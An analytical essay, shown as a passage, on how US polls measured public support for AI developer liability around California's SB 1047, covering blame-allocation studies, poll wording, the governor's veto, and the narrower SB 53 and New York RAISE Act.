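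One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. With the AI system removed, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If each party paid only its own share of a $100,000 loss, the victim would recover $75,000 under the second split, including $30,000 from the company. Under the first split, the victim would recover $90,000 if the company also covered the AI system's share, which would bring the company's payment to $55,000.

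This shift was unusually large, but its direction was common. In 71 of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI system, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. In 26 of 95, they took on more than they would have if everyone's share had grown in proportion. A poll question about whether a company should be liable cannot measure these differences, because a respondent who thinks the company is 5% at fault and one who thinks it is 90% at fault can both say yes.

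Nguyen and colleagues did not include a catastrophe among their cases. They treated the developer and the deploying company as one party, reasoning that two corporations can settle by contract who pays, a freedom that SB 1047 would have limited. They also review earlier experiments on self-driving cars, which had mixed results on whether people blame an automated driver more or less than a human one.

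### A robocall and a virus

AIPI's poll of 12 February 2024 comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same 1,103 voters answered questions about several kinds of misuse. 75% supported developer liability when people used AI-generated content for scams and deceptive political tactics, and 67% supported it when an individual used a model to help create a virus. The eight-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce in a sample of that size, and suggests, if anything, that voters were less willing to hold developers liable for the virus, the greater danger.

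Another question in the poll makes that reading doubtful. AIPI asked about ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company whose technology someone had used to imitate President Biden in a robocall telling New Hampshire residents not to vote in the Democratic primary. Here 66% supported holding the company liable and 14% opposed it, almost the same as the 67% to 13% for the virus. (The release also says that more than 80% wanted ElevenLabs to be liable, probably by confusing this result with the 84% for fake political content in general.)

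Support may have matched on the robocall and virus questions because both drew attention to a particular misuse of a model by someone outside the company. The questions with higher support described misuse in general terms. On political deception alone, support ranged from 66% to 84%, so the wording affected the result more than whether the harm was a scam or a virus.

Two other studies varied the severity of harm but did not ask about legal liability. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility in two cases. One was a student's wrong homework answer, and the other was false health advice that a user shared online during an emergency, contributing to widespread harm. The user in the health case did more than the student to spread the error, and participants ranked the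 two cases in separate surveys before and after the main part of the study. A change in the rankings could therefore have causes other than severity.

In April 2026, YouGov asked 1,082 American adults about things that AI tools might do (*AI Usage poll results*, 2026). Respondents opposed instructions for making weapons by 76% to 7%, and "undressed" images of real adults by 76% to 11%. Fewer, 59%, opposed definitive medical diagnoses, and respondents were almost evenly divided on investment advice. Their objections to an AI's output evidently did not depend only on how many people it could hurt. However, "weapons" could mean anything from a homemade gun to a nerve agent, and people can object to an output without wanting its developer to be liable for the consequences.

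### Separate polls on everyday harm

Most questions about faulty advice come from sponsors with a stake in the answer. *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, an opinion article in the online magazine The Argument, reported the magazine's own poll and argued for liability. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a survey for an advocacy group. CXM reported a survey from Pearl.com, an AI search company that competes with the chatbots its respondents were judging. The table compares these questions with AIPI's July 2024 question about liability for catastrophes.

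| Poll | Sample | Harm and defendant | Result | What spoils the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 26–27 January 2024 | 975 US voters | Companies "creating AI models for deepfake porn" | 87% for liability | Suggests a tool built for abuse |
| AIPI, 12 February 2024 | 1,103 US voters | Companies whose models people use for fake political content | 84% for, 4% against | National sample; misuse by others |
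| Same poll | Same | Developers, for scams and deceptive political tactics | 75% for | Two kinds of harm in one question |
| Same poll | Same | ElevenLabs, for the Biden robocall | 66% for, 14% against | A named company and a real event |
| All About Cookies, February 2024 | 1,000 US adults | Makers of AI tools, for illegal content | 12% chose them | Only one party allowed |
| YouGov, 17 markets | Over 18,000 consumers | Chatbot developers, for inaccurate information | 26% chose them | Only one party allowed; blame, not legal liability |
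| Pearl.com, 2025 | US adults | "AI platforms", for inaccuracies | 57% for legal responsibility | No injury required |
| The Argument, 2025 | US voters | Companies, for chatbot advice that leads to harm | 79% for | Combines "definitely" and "probably" |
| Demand Progress, 6–11 September 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Developers or deployers, for faulty recommendations | 59% for, 20% for shielding companies | The other option mentioned biological and chemical weapons |

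The Demand Progress question mixed the two kinds of harm. The option in favour of liability described individuals suffering from misleading, illegal or faulty recommendations. The option against it was for Congress to protect companies from liability for unintended harm, and its example was help in building or using a biological or chemical weapon. Respondents who wanted to protect companies from lawsuits over faulty recommendations but not over chemical weapons had no suitable answer. The 59% is therefore not a clean measure of support for everyday liability, and it does not show what respondents thought about liability for catastrophes.

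None of these questions specified whether the company had been careless. No known poll asked about a developer's liability for defamation or discrimination, although both are already reaching courts and legislatures. In the Illinois poll, 90% opposed exempting AI companies from liability, but according to the poll's sponsor, whom Miller quotes, the question was about exemption in general and not about any particular harm.

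When pollsters asked about the company without making respondents choose between it and someone else, majorities favoured liability for both catastrophic and everyday harms. Support was between 67% and 80% in AIPI's questions about catastrophes and viruses, and between 57% and 87% for everyday harms. These ranges overlap too much to rank the two kinds of liability, and neither side can claim that the public singled out catastrophes for special treatment or excused developers from liability for them.

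### Reasons to expect a difference

Support for liability was no higher for the virus than for scams, even though voters take extreme risks seriously. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute survey, 83% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). Another AI Policy Institute poll that year found that 46% preferred to focus on powerful unknown threats and 22% on weaker known ones in the near term. Support for liability may not rise with the scale of the disaster because most people already favour it once an AI has caused any serious injury, which leaves little room for an increase. Consistent with this explanation, support was 57% for inaccuracies in Pearl.com's poll and 79% for advice with harmful outcomes in The Argument's, though the two polls differ in other ways.

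Distrust of technology companies could have a similar effect, and it has grown. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52% of voters in 2026 considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019. Distrust favours catastrophe liability over everyday liability only if people trust companies less with extreme risks than with ordinary ones, and no poll discussed here measured that. People also judge companies strictly in ordinary cases. Research reviewed by Nguyen and colleagues found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

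There is little sign in the polls that respondents were less unsure about liability for everyday harms than for catastrophes, even though everyday harms such as scam calls are more familiar than an AI model shutting down a power grid. About 20% took neither side on the virus, on the ElevenLabs robocall and on catastrophe liability in California, and 21% were unsure in the Demand Progress survey. Only the general question on fake political content left noticeably fewer people undecided, at 12%.

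Having an identifiable victim may have mattered more. AIPI asked about deepfake pornography shortly after sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, and 84% of respondents said those images increased their concern about AI. In that poll, 87% supported company liability, the highest share in the table. The Institute for Family Studies found that 90% of respondents supported families' right to sue over chatbots that harm children. An Illinois bill described by Fortune (2026) would make developers liable for serious harm to a child, while requiring safety plans and incident reports for catastrophic risks.

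Respondents can also blame an identifiable victim. In Nguyen and colleagues' fake kidnapping case, the scammer cloned a voice from videos the wife had posted, and the scam succeeded because the husband did not check the story. Mock jurors who assign the couple part of the fault reduce the damages the couple can recover. The residents of a city that loses its electricity have done nothing comparable. Sympathy for a known victim may raise support for everyday-harm liability in a poll, while arguments about the victim's own conduct lower the amount a company would pay in court.

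When a criminal misuses a model, respondents have someone other than the developer to hold responsible, whether the harm is catastrophic or everyday. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted by The Argument, compared AI models to electric motors, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will use them to build a bomb. The magazine replied that chatbots are carefully designed products, some of which act independently, and that nearly everyone uses them through the company that made and controls them. It accepted that this reply is weaker for a model that a criminal has retrained on his own computer.

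Voters seem to have given Ng's argument limited weight. Every AIPI question in the table involved misuse by someone other than the company, yet at least 66% of respondents supported company liability in each case. Respondents were closer to Ng's view when they had to choose one culprit, with 72% choosing the user in the All About Cookies survey.

### Who would bring the case

Under existing law, victims themselves bring most cases over everyday harm, whereas only the Attorney General could have enforced SB 1047's safety duties. Pollsters seldom told respondents about this difference.

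Defamation cases show how the existing system works. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, claims that it lost customers because Google's AI falsely reported that the state had sued it over deceptive sales practices. The Daily Upside (2025) reported that the case was still developing in December 2025. By then, it reported, Meta had settled one defamation claim over AI output, and a judge had dismissed another in which the journalist who received the false statement had realised that the chatbot made it up. Federal law usually protects websites from liability for what other people post, but UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) argues that this protection does not cover text an AI composes itself. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) predicted that courts would keep adapting traditional defamation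 law to such disputes.

In 2026, Colorado passed a law that divides fault for discrimination between developers and deployers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the law applies to state discrimination claims over consequential decisions that automated systems materially influenced, and it makes each company liable based on its relative fault.

Existing law also covers large-scale harms. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* analyses how tort law would apply to developers when their models inflict such harm or other people use the models to inflict it. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General sue over harms short of a disaster. According to The Argument, the state could have sued if an AI talked someone into suicide after the company that built it had ignored warning signs or made it impossible to take offline. But a breach of the bill's duties would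 have had to cause the death, so bad advice from a chatbot alone would not have been enough.

A voter can, without contradiction, support lawsuits by victims but oppose giving a state official new powers, or prefer that the Attorney General bring the suits instead of private lawyers. Demand Progress mentioned individuals as those who would hold companies liable. *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Fairclough and Blank, 2024), from the polling group Data for Progress, likewise reported support for letting people sue over sexually explicit AI content that depicts them. AIPI did not specify who would sue over a catastrophe.

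Respondents might have thought the bill less necessary if they had known that victims can already sue. Voice of the People (2024) presented respondents with the argument that tests of AI programs before use should not be required because existing law would hold a program's maker, or the organisation using it, liable for any harm it caused. A little over half found this convincing. Used against SB 1047, the same argument would have omitted that negligence suits can be hard to win and that the state could seek an injunction before any harm occurred. None of the California polls with published wording mentioned that victims could already sue, so none measured how many respondents would still have wanted the state to be able to sue as well.

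## What the polls told legislators and the governor, and what they did

The groups that paid for the SB 1047 polls wanted to influence decisions in Sacramento. One of them, AIPI, said in the release for its September poll that its mission was to use Americans' feelings about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and that the field lacked an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion". A pollster with that aim can still ask fair questions, but it has a reason to publish when politicians are about to decide and to lead with the results most likely to sway them.

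### From press release to politician

The Future of Life Institute publicised AIPI's July poll on 23 July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. Two weeks later, AIPI polled on Anthropic's proposed amendments. In AIPI's release, its director, Daniel Colson, said that policymakers "must take note of this undeniable public mandate". Economic Security Project Action published its national poll on 18 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, and led with the 80% who wanted him to sign it, a figure from the question that offered no "not sure" answer.

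Just before the final floor votes, according to The American Prospect, the Chamber of Commerce promoted its own poll and got the figures into POLITICO's California newsletter, which also carried AIPI's latest result. The two polls put support for the bill at 28% and 70%, so legislators who read the newsletter could cite whichever figure suited the vote they already intended to cast.

Senator Wiener attacked the Chamber's poll question in August. After the veto, his office's release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, cited "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in repeated public polling but gave no percentages and named no pollster. It listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of the bill but didn't mention that they or their affiliates had paid for two of the polls.

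In a statement quoted in a forum post, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, the sponsors listed "77% of California voters" as members of the coalition behind the bill, alongside unions, academics and the legislature. The unions and academics had chosen to back SB 1047, but the 77% figure came from a May poll whose respondents approved of a one-paragraph description of an unnamed proposal.

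These documented uses of the polls show that the figures circulated among people who mattered to the bill, but not that any politician changed position because of a poll. Any influence has to be inferred from politicians' incentives and the order of events.

### Rewards, penalties and blame

AIPI's July poll included three questions about politicians, which *SB 1047 Survey* reports in full. The table gives the results by party.

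| Question | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How should your state representatives vote? | For the bill | 47% | 56% | 38% | 39% |
| | Against | 15% | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| Should Newsom sign it? | Sign | 52% | 66% | 40% | 38% |
| | Veto | 14% | 7% | 13% | 28% |
| If your representative supported it, how would that affect your vote? | More likely to back them | 38% | 47% | 29% | 30% |
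| | More likely to oppose them | 16% | 11% | 15% | 25% |
| | No difference | 47% | 42% | 56% | 45% |

In every party, more voters said they would reward a supporter of the bill than punish one. But the most common answer was that it would make no difference, and the poll probably understates how many people would have ignored the issue in a real election, because respondents had just answered a dozen questions about the bill. In November they would be choosing between candidates with many other issues in mind, and few would have read anything about SB 1047 that day.

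"More likely" answers are also weak evidence that a representative would gain votes. A committed Democrat with a Democratic representative can truthfully say that the bill makes her more likely to vote for him, even though she would have done so anyway. He gains a vote only if she would otherwise have stayed home or backed someone else.

Political scientists use "salience" for how much an issue matters to voters when they vote. Suppose 62,000 of a district's voters support a bill and 25,000 oppose it. If one supporter in 500 would switch candidates over the bill, a legislator who opposes it loses 124 votes. If one opponent in 50 would switch, a legislator who supports it loses 500. These switching rates are invented, but they show how a small group that cares a lot can outweigh a majority that cares little. A legislator may also need money or endorsements from organisations that follow the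 bill closely.

AIPI acknowledged in its releases that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics", because its effects had so far been only moderate. David Binder Research, however, reported after its May poll that the vast majority of voters considered state action on AI safety a very high priority. Both statements can be true, because people readily call a danger a high priority when a pollster asks about it alone. To measure salience, a pollster would have to ask respondents to rank AI against housing, crime or the cost of living.

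Because SB 1047 was a low-salience issue, politicians could support or oppose it with little electoral risk. The newsletter *AI policy flame wars*, written before the Assembly vote, argued that legislators would not risk losing an election by supporting the bill, because AI companies were not major employers in most of the state. It also predicted that a vote for the bill would please organised labour, which, unlike investors, could turn out voters. By the same reasoning, a governor could veto the bill without much fear of losing votes.

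AIPI tried to make a veto politically riskier with its late-August poll. It asked whether Californians would blame Newsom if he vetoed SB 1047 and an AI-enabled catastrophe followed, and reported in its headline that they would. Respondents had to assume that the disaster had happened, which made it easy to say they would blame him. Newsom had to consider how likely such a disaster was and whether it would come before his final term ended in January 2027. If he thought it unlikely, he would also have thought he was unlikely to be blamed. AIPI could have tested the more immediate political risk by asking what voters would think of him if he vetoed the bill and nothing went wrong.

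### Whether California should act without Congress

Opponents often argued that the federal government should handle AI safety, and the Chamber's poll appeared to show that voters agreed. Rosenblatt reported that 51% thought policies for safe and responsible AI were best addressed at the federal level, 25% said the state level and 24% did not know. But a month later, AIPI's poll with Dean Ball found that 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI.

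The main difference between the questions is whether respondents could assume that Congress would act. Bold Decision, the Chamber's pollster, asked where policy was "best addressed", so a respondent could picture a working federal law and prefer it to a state one. Colson and Ball asked what California should do without such a law, so the same voter could reasonably answer the two questions differently.

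Each question also came with arguments that favoured its sponsor's side, or in Ball's case his own. Bold Decision's respondents had just read about state bureaucrats, fines and companies leaving California. The federal option in the September poll included the argument that separate state laws would create a confusing patchwork and deter innovation, but it still drew 17 points less support than the federal answer in the Chamber's poll. The share of respondents without an answer fell by five points, and the two falls add up to the 22-point rise in support for state action.

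AIPI had reported an even higher figure in July, when 57% said California should lead on regulating AI and 16% said it should avoid harsh regulations. That question offered lighter rules as the alternative, not federal ones, so the 57% is weak evidence of which government respondents wanted to act. Republicans split more narrowly, 38% to 29%.

Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that OpenAI favored federal regulation and urged a veto. Newsom did not adopt that argument in his veto message, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted – especially absent federal action by Congress". His position was closer to that of the plurality in the September poll than to the Chamber's, which makes the veto harder to explain as deference to voters who wanted the federal government to decide.

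### The decisions in order

If the polls influenced politicians, the results should have been available before the politicians made their decisions, and those decisions should have matched the results at least some of the time.

| Decision in 2024 | Polls on SB 1047 already available | How the decision compares |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May: the Senate passes the bill 32–1 | None | No result to follow |
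| 15 August: Wiener's amendments | May poll; AIPI's July and early-August polls | Against the August majorities on three points |
| 28–29 August: the Assembly passes it 48–16, the Senate 30–9 | Also the Chamber's poll and AIPI's third | With AIPI's polls, against the Chamber's |
| 29 September: the veto | Also YouGov's poll and AIPI's with Ball | Against every poll except the Chamber's |

Polling on SB 1047 could not have influenced the first Senate vote, the most lopsided in the bill's history, because no one had published any results yet. David Binder Research was still interviewing people on 21 May, the day of the vote, and finished the next day. Senators could have known that AI safety rules were popular in general, because AIPI's 2023 survey on a forerunner of the bill had been out for months.

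Opposition in the Senate then grew from one vote to nine over the summer, while AIPI's published support figures rose from 59% to 70%. Seven senators had abstained in May, so some of the new opponents may only have made up their minds. The polls may also have kept a few senators from defecting, but the vote totals would not show this. The dates do rule out the idea that each favourable poll brought more votes.

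The August amendments are the clearest case of politicians acting against majorities in published polls. They removed the Frontier Model Division, which 56% of AIPI's respondents had wanted to keep, and went against majorities on enforcement before harm and on redacted safety protocols. In its release, AIPI treated all of these changes as proposals that legislators could still reject, so the release almost certainly came out before 15 August.

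Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, attributes the amendments to industry advice, and Brice reported that Anthropic was heavily involved. Wiener had good reason to listen to the company. After the changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", which helped him answer the claim that no serious developer could accept it. The majorities in the polls also held their views weakly. More than a quarter of AIPI's respondents had no opinion on the Division, and few people are likely to have cared whether a safety bill came with its own regulator. Wiener needed the governor's signature, so giving up an unfamiliar agency to reduce industry opposition was probably sensible, though this account of his reasoning is an inference.

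The Assembly passed the bill by three to one within days of the Chamber poll's release. The poll may have encouraged some of those who voted no.

### What Newsom wrote

The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) contains Newsom's full message. He objected mainly that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risk. Smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, he wrote, and a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to basic functions whenever a large system performed them. He wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how that was changing.

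Newsom cited no poll in his veto message and did not mention liability, the part of the bill that opponents had attacked most persistently. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". "Bad actors" could mean careless developers or criminals who misuse their models, so the sentence does not commit him to a view on who should pay.

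The polls had barely tested Newsom's main objection, that computing power was a poor way to decide which models to regulate. The arguments against the bill in their published questions concerned innovation, red tape, open-source AI, startups and concentrated power. The closest to his objection, in AIPI's poll with Ball, was that legislation should focus on current harms. Respondents never had to judge whether computing power was a good criterion. Newsom could therefore have accepted every figure AIPI published and still believed that voters had not considered his objection.

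Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are less contradictory than Wiener suggested, since a law can cover too few models while regulating too many of their uses. Wiener made a stronger complaint when he said he would have welcomed this input "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". The bill had included a size threshold for months, and an objection raised only with the veto came too late for an amendment.

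### Explanations for the veto

One explanation for the AI veto is that Newsom meant what he wrote, which is consistent with his earlier remarks and vetoes. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that he told a technology conference that month that he wanted to preserve California's dominance and innovation while addressing the more extreme fears about AI. He had also twice vetoed union-backed bills requiring human operators in heavy autonomous trucks.

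Newsom's conduct a year later suggests that the size threshold was not his decisive reason for vetoing SB 1047. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a law that again covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If ignoring smaller models was an unacceptable flaw in 2024, SB 53 had the same flaw. Newsom may have changed his mind after hearing from the experts he appointed. It seems likelier that he objected more to what SB 1047 required of developers than to which developers it covered, though this is also an inference.

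Supporters of the bill blamed lobbying for the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the bill's failure showed the "enduring power and influence" of a wealthy industry, and called the veto a disconnect between the public interest and policy. The industry had access to Newsom. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom's whose birthday party the governor had attended, to seek a veto. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall.

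Spending figures are less informative. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that total covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. Newsom also did not always side with industry groups. That year he signed a bill restricting addictive social media feeds for minors over their objections. Access and donations show that companies could make their case to him, but do not prove that they bought the result.

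Some opposition came from groups other than companies protecting their profits. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* that a developer could test its model properly and still be liable after someone else modified it to cause harm. He supported regulating AI in other ways. Eight groups, including the free-market R Street Institute, signed a letter urging a veto, announced in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, which dismissed the bill as a response to science fiction.

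Opposition to the bill from members of his own party gave Newsom political cover for a veto. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked him to veto it. They wrote that methods for measuring and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill concentrated on extreme scenarios while largely ignoring demonstrable harms such as deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi published her own statement against it the next day. Like the letter's signers, Newsom demanded evidence and paid attention to known risks in his veto message, though he accepted that catastrophic risk was a problem to solve. The letter may have persuaded him or suited a decision he had reached for other reasons, or he and the signers may have drawn on arguments already common among opponents.

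Garrison Lovely argued in The Guardian that Pelosi's intervention was probably the bill's "death knell". He pointed to the industry's political donations to the letter's first three signatories, and to speculation that Pelosi wanted to weaken Wiener, a likely rival to her daughter for her seat in Congress. The donations are on record, but Lovely gave no direct evidence that they or family ambition motivated anyone's opposition.

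Newsom's account, given days before the veto, is consistent with several of these explanations. He told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was a bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He had also listened backstage at a conference as two AI experts argued for and against signing it. The people he described could reach him directly. If the polls influenced him at all, they may have affected his promise to keep working on AI safety more than his decision on the bill, but a governor who sincerely wanted safety rules would have made the same promise regardless of the polls.

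The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, more than the 27 needed for an override, and the Assembly with 48, six short of the required 54. The legislature let the deadline pass without an override. It had not overridden a governor in more than four decades, so this is weak evidence about how much legislators thought their constituents cared.

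### Catastrophe liability after SB 1047

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, and other experts would help the state design safeguards. Their working group reported in June 2025, and Wiener built SB 53, which the Senate had passed 37–0, on its recommendations.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and protect certain employees who raise concerns. The committee's analysis called this a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The law does not set a standard of reasonable care for the plan, so a developer with a weak plan can comply with the law if it describes the plan honestly and carries it out. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office stated in *What They Are Saying* that the bill "does not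 impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

The Attorney General can still seek civil penalties for violations of SB 53, but late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for any model that cost over $100 million to train. SB 53 also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

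In a hypothetical case, an attacker uses a model's instructions to black out part of California, causing $600 million of damage but no injuries. SB 1047 would have treated this as a critical harm if the instructions were precise enough. Under SB 53, the damage falls below the threshold, and a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The grid's owner could still sue for negligence under existing law, but SB 53 would give the owner no new claim.

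Public opinion had not obviously turned against the provisions that disappeared. In AIPI's polls, 70% supported liability for catastrophes in July 2024 and 80% did in early August. In the early-August poll, 69% also wanted whistleblower protections to cover contractors, but the legislature removed that coverage from SB 53 in the bill's final weeks. Companies had good reason to fight liability hardest, because it could cost them far more than publishing a plan. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the Chamber of Commerce moved from outright opposition to opposing the bill unless legislators amended it. Wiener's office promoted the bill in a release that cited endorsements from researchers and company founders but no polling.

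OpenAI continued to resist separate state requirements. It argued that companies following looser federal or international guidelines should be free to ignore California's rules, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The agreed version relies on disclosure and incident reports, with maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Like SB 1047, it leaves enforcement to the state's Attorney General and creates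 no right for victims to sue.

In 2026, Illinois legislators were instead considering whether to shield developers from some liability for catastrophes, as SB 3444 would do. Advocacy groups commissioned the poll in which about 90% of respondents opposed exemptions. The Illinois bill on harm to children also relies on safety plans and incident reports to address catastrophic risks.

Anthropic, itself an AI developer, sponsored the July 2026 Massachusetts survey, which tested support for a penalty with the same $1 million maximum as SB 53.
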